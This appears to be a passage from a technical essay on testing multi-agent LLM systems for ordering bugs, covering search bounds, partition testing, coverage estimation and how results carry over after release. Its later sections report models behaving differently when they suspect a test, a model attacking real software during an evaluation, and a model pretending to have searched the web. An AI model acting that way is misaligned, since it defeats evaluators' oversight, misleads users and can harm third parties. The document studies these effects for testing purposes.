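At $1 a run, the search to depth 2 now costs $24,000 instead of $1,200. A team that stops after 1,200 runs is guaranteed only a 14% chance of finding the bug. PCT often does much better than its guarantee, but a tester can't rely on that for a bug nobody has found yet.

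In practice, nobody knows q in advance. Turning the bound round gives an upper limit on q after N clean runs:

q ≤ 3 · n · k^(d−1) / N

After 24,000 clean runs, at most about 5% of response functions permit a given bug of depth 2. After only 1,200 clean runs, that upper bound is 100%, so the tests rule out only a bug that every response function permits.

### New orders or new answers

A tester can use 24,000 runs in different ways. The table shows the guaranteed chance of finding a bug of depth 2 when q is 0.05.

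| How the tester divides the runs | Chance of finding the bug |
| --- | --- |
| One response function, 24,000 random schedules | 5% |
| 60 response functions, 400 random schedules each | 85% |
| A new response function and a new schedule every time | 95% |

If every run uses the same resources, it is best to sample new answers from the agents in each run. Testing many schedules with one response function can reveal the failure only if that function permits it.

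A cache can change this calculation. If answers are repeatable, 400 systematic runs are certain to find any bug of depth 2 that the response function permits. Repeating this for 59 response functions takes 23,600 runs and gives a 95% chance of finding the bug. If nine tenths of the prompts in each reordered run are already cached, each of these runs costs about $0.10 and the whole search about $2,400. The saving is smaller if reordering makes most prompts new.

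If the fault is in a lock or the orchestrator, and the agents would trigger it whatever they wrote, new answers add little. Then q is close to 1, and the tester should use the budget for new schedules, preferably with scripted agents.

### Why a few random partitions can cover so much

Jepsen often finds bugs with a small number of random network partitions, even though there are about 6 × 10^29 ways to split 100 machines into two groups. *Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?* (Majumdar and Niksic, 2018) explains this by counting the situations a test has to produce instead of the possible splits.

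Suppose a bug appears whenever two particular machines can't communicate. The tester doesn't know which two, so the goal is to separate every pair at least once. Any random split separates a given pair with probability p of at least one half, however many machines there are. After N splits, the chance of having missed that pair is at most (1 − p)^N. With m pairs, the chance of having missed any of them is at most m(1 − p)^N. To keep this below ε, it is enough to have

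N ≥ (ln m + ln(1/ε)) / p

The number of random splits needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. For 100 machines there are 4,950 pairs, and a slightly tighter version of the calculation shows that 17 random splits separate all of them with 95% probability. For 1,000 machines, 24 splits are enough.

More complicated bugs take more tests to find, but often not many. Jepsen found one in Kafka, a system that stores streams of records on several machines. A network partition separated the leader and the coordination service from two backup machines, and the leader went on accepting records alone. A second partition then isolated the leader, one of the outdated backups took over, and the records the leader had accepted alone were lost. Majumdar and Niksic calculate that 50 random pairs of partitions would reproduce this pattern with at least 80% probability, whichever machines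 held the two roles.

A clean test result shows that the tests covered certain situations, but it doesn't rule out bugs in them. For a bug to appear, the right reads and writes must also happen at the right time. The tester also has to write an oracle, the check that decides whether a run failed.

Failures that depend on which agents can't reach each other can be easier to cover than failures that depend on the order of events, because the chance of separating two agents doesn't fall as the system grows. PCT's guaranteed chance of finding an ordering bug falls as runs get longer, and Majumdar and Niksic use it to show that a small set of tests need not exist. For four agents and 100 steps, there are up to 10,000 pairs of constraints, so covering all of them with 95% probability takes about 4,900 random runs. The 1,200 runs in the earlier calculation were enough only for one particular bug.

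### Estimating what the tests have not yet seen

The rule of three uses only the number of runs, while *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) also uses the behaviour observed in them. Its method comes from ecology, where researchers use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many they have missed. *STADS* treats each run as a caught animal and the run's behaviour as the animal's species.

If f₁ behaviours have appeared exactly once in N runs, the estimated chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is

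f₁ / N

The estimated chance that the next run will show a new behaviour is f₁/N, where N is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. If one of the N runs is picked at random, its behaviour is new compared with the other runs only if it appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking such a run is f₁/N. In one of Böhme's examples, AFL, a tool that generates random program inputs, had found 447 behaviours exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would show something new was about 7 in a million.

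For agents, a tester might define a behaviour as the sequence in which the agents read and write shared records. If 12 sequences appear exactly once in 1,000 runs, about 1.2% of further runs should show a new sequence. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), when no run has failed, this estimate can also serve as an upper bound on the chance that the next run fails, because a failure would be a new behaviour. Here the rule of three gives a lower figure, 0.3%, but the 1.2% is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing because it shows that the tests are still reaching new sequences.

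The estimate depends heavily on how the tester defines a behaviour. If the definition includes the agents' full text, nearly every run is unique and the estimate stays near 100%. If it includes only "pass" or "fail", a long series of clean runs gives an estimate of zero, which is far too reassuring.

The estimate also assumes that earlier results don't influence later tests. AFL breaks this assumption by building new inputs from successful old ones. When Böhme ran it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, the estimates still became more accurate as testing continued. A search guided by a language model, such as the one in *REINS*, would break the assumption in a similar way, but nobody appears to have tested how accurate the estimate is for agents.

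Like the rule of three, the method covers only conflicts that the test tasks can produce. The number of new sequences can therefore fall towards zero while other conflicts remain unseen.

### What changes after release

The argument's last premise is that results carry over from the test to the deployed system. A change in speed alone can make this false. In the simulated account, the refund disappears if A's model takes longer than 5 seconds. Suppose the tester samples A's latency between 2 and 4.5 seconds, and 1,000 runs pass. After release, the model's provider gets busier, and latency becomes evenly distributed between 2 and 8 seconds. Half of all runs now lose the refund, although the test put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3%.

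PCT would have found this bug at any latency, because it picks the order of events directly. The results of a search over orders therefore depend less on timing than a measured failure rate does.

| Change after release | Effect on a measured failure rate | Effect on a clean search over orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slower models or heavier load | The rate may be out of date | Still valid unless timeouts or retries add steps |
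| More agents | The rate may be out of date | Weaker, because n and k both grow |
| A new model version | The rate may be out of date | Still valid for scripted tests, but tests with the old model need repeating |
| A tool reads or writes something new | The rate may be out of date | Needs repeating with the new reads and writes |

Doubling the system to eight agents and 200 steps raises the number of runs needed at depth 2 from about 1,200 to 4,800, even if q is 1.

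The work people give agents also changes. In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Mid-deployment updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation.

### Models that notice the test

A model may answer differently if it suspects it is being tested. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure covers one model in one test, and a model that considers whether it is being evaluated may still decide that the situation is real.

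There is some evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative.

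Anthropic's audit linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of the effect's size or direction.

In an ordering test, an agent that suspects it is being tested might reread the balance before writing, which would hide a lost update. An agent that thinks the account isn't real might instead take less care and cause failures it would otherwise avoid. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a test. In replications, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears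 to believe it is in a simulation.

More realistic tests may reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Simulations that started from real conversations had rates within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use on all three of the study's measures of awareness. Testers could start from real agent tasks, with personal details removed, instead of an account that holds exactly $100.

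Scripted agents can't notice a test, so this problem doesn't affect what they reveal about locks or the orchestrator.

### Comparing test results with deployed systems

No published study appears to have compared ordering failures found before release with those that occurred in a deployed agent system. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of failure.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5 models to predict how often new models would misbehave after release. They kept the earlier part of each conversation, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to count 20 types of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same checks to real conversations. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor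 of two to five of the actual rate.

The simulation's worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Such differences could also distort ordering tests, which depend even more on tools that keep their state and respond at realistic speeds. The study regenerated one reply at a time, so it did not test how several agents' steps interleave.

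A good correlation can also look more useful than it is. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation did. The simulation was better mainly where rates changed, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories that had changed by at least half.

Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, made a similar comparison for a customer-service agent at the bank Nubank, using 250 simulated conversations and 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of the agent. The simulated and real scores were highly correlated, though four versions are very few for a correlation. In a later live trial, a model chosen with the help of simulation raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points. But the simulator made up the tools' replies instead of running the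 bank's systems, so it did not test latency, lasting changes to records or other side effects, which are the conditions under which ordering failures arise.

A direct comparison for ordering failures would be difficult, because a team normally fixes the bugs it finds before release and never sees whether they would have occurred. The team could search logs from before a fix for the order that caused the failure in the test. It could also work backwards from each failure in deployment and check why the tests missed it. The order may have needed a scheduling point that the test lacked, the model may have given an answer that no test run had sampled, a tool may have behaved differently from its simulation, or the oracle may have passed a bad result. This check requires the deployed system to log the order of tool calls and messages, and what each agent had read when it acted.
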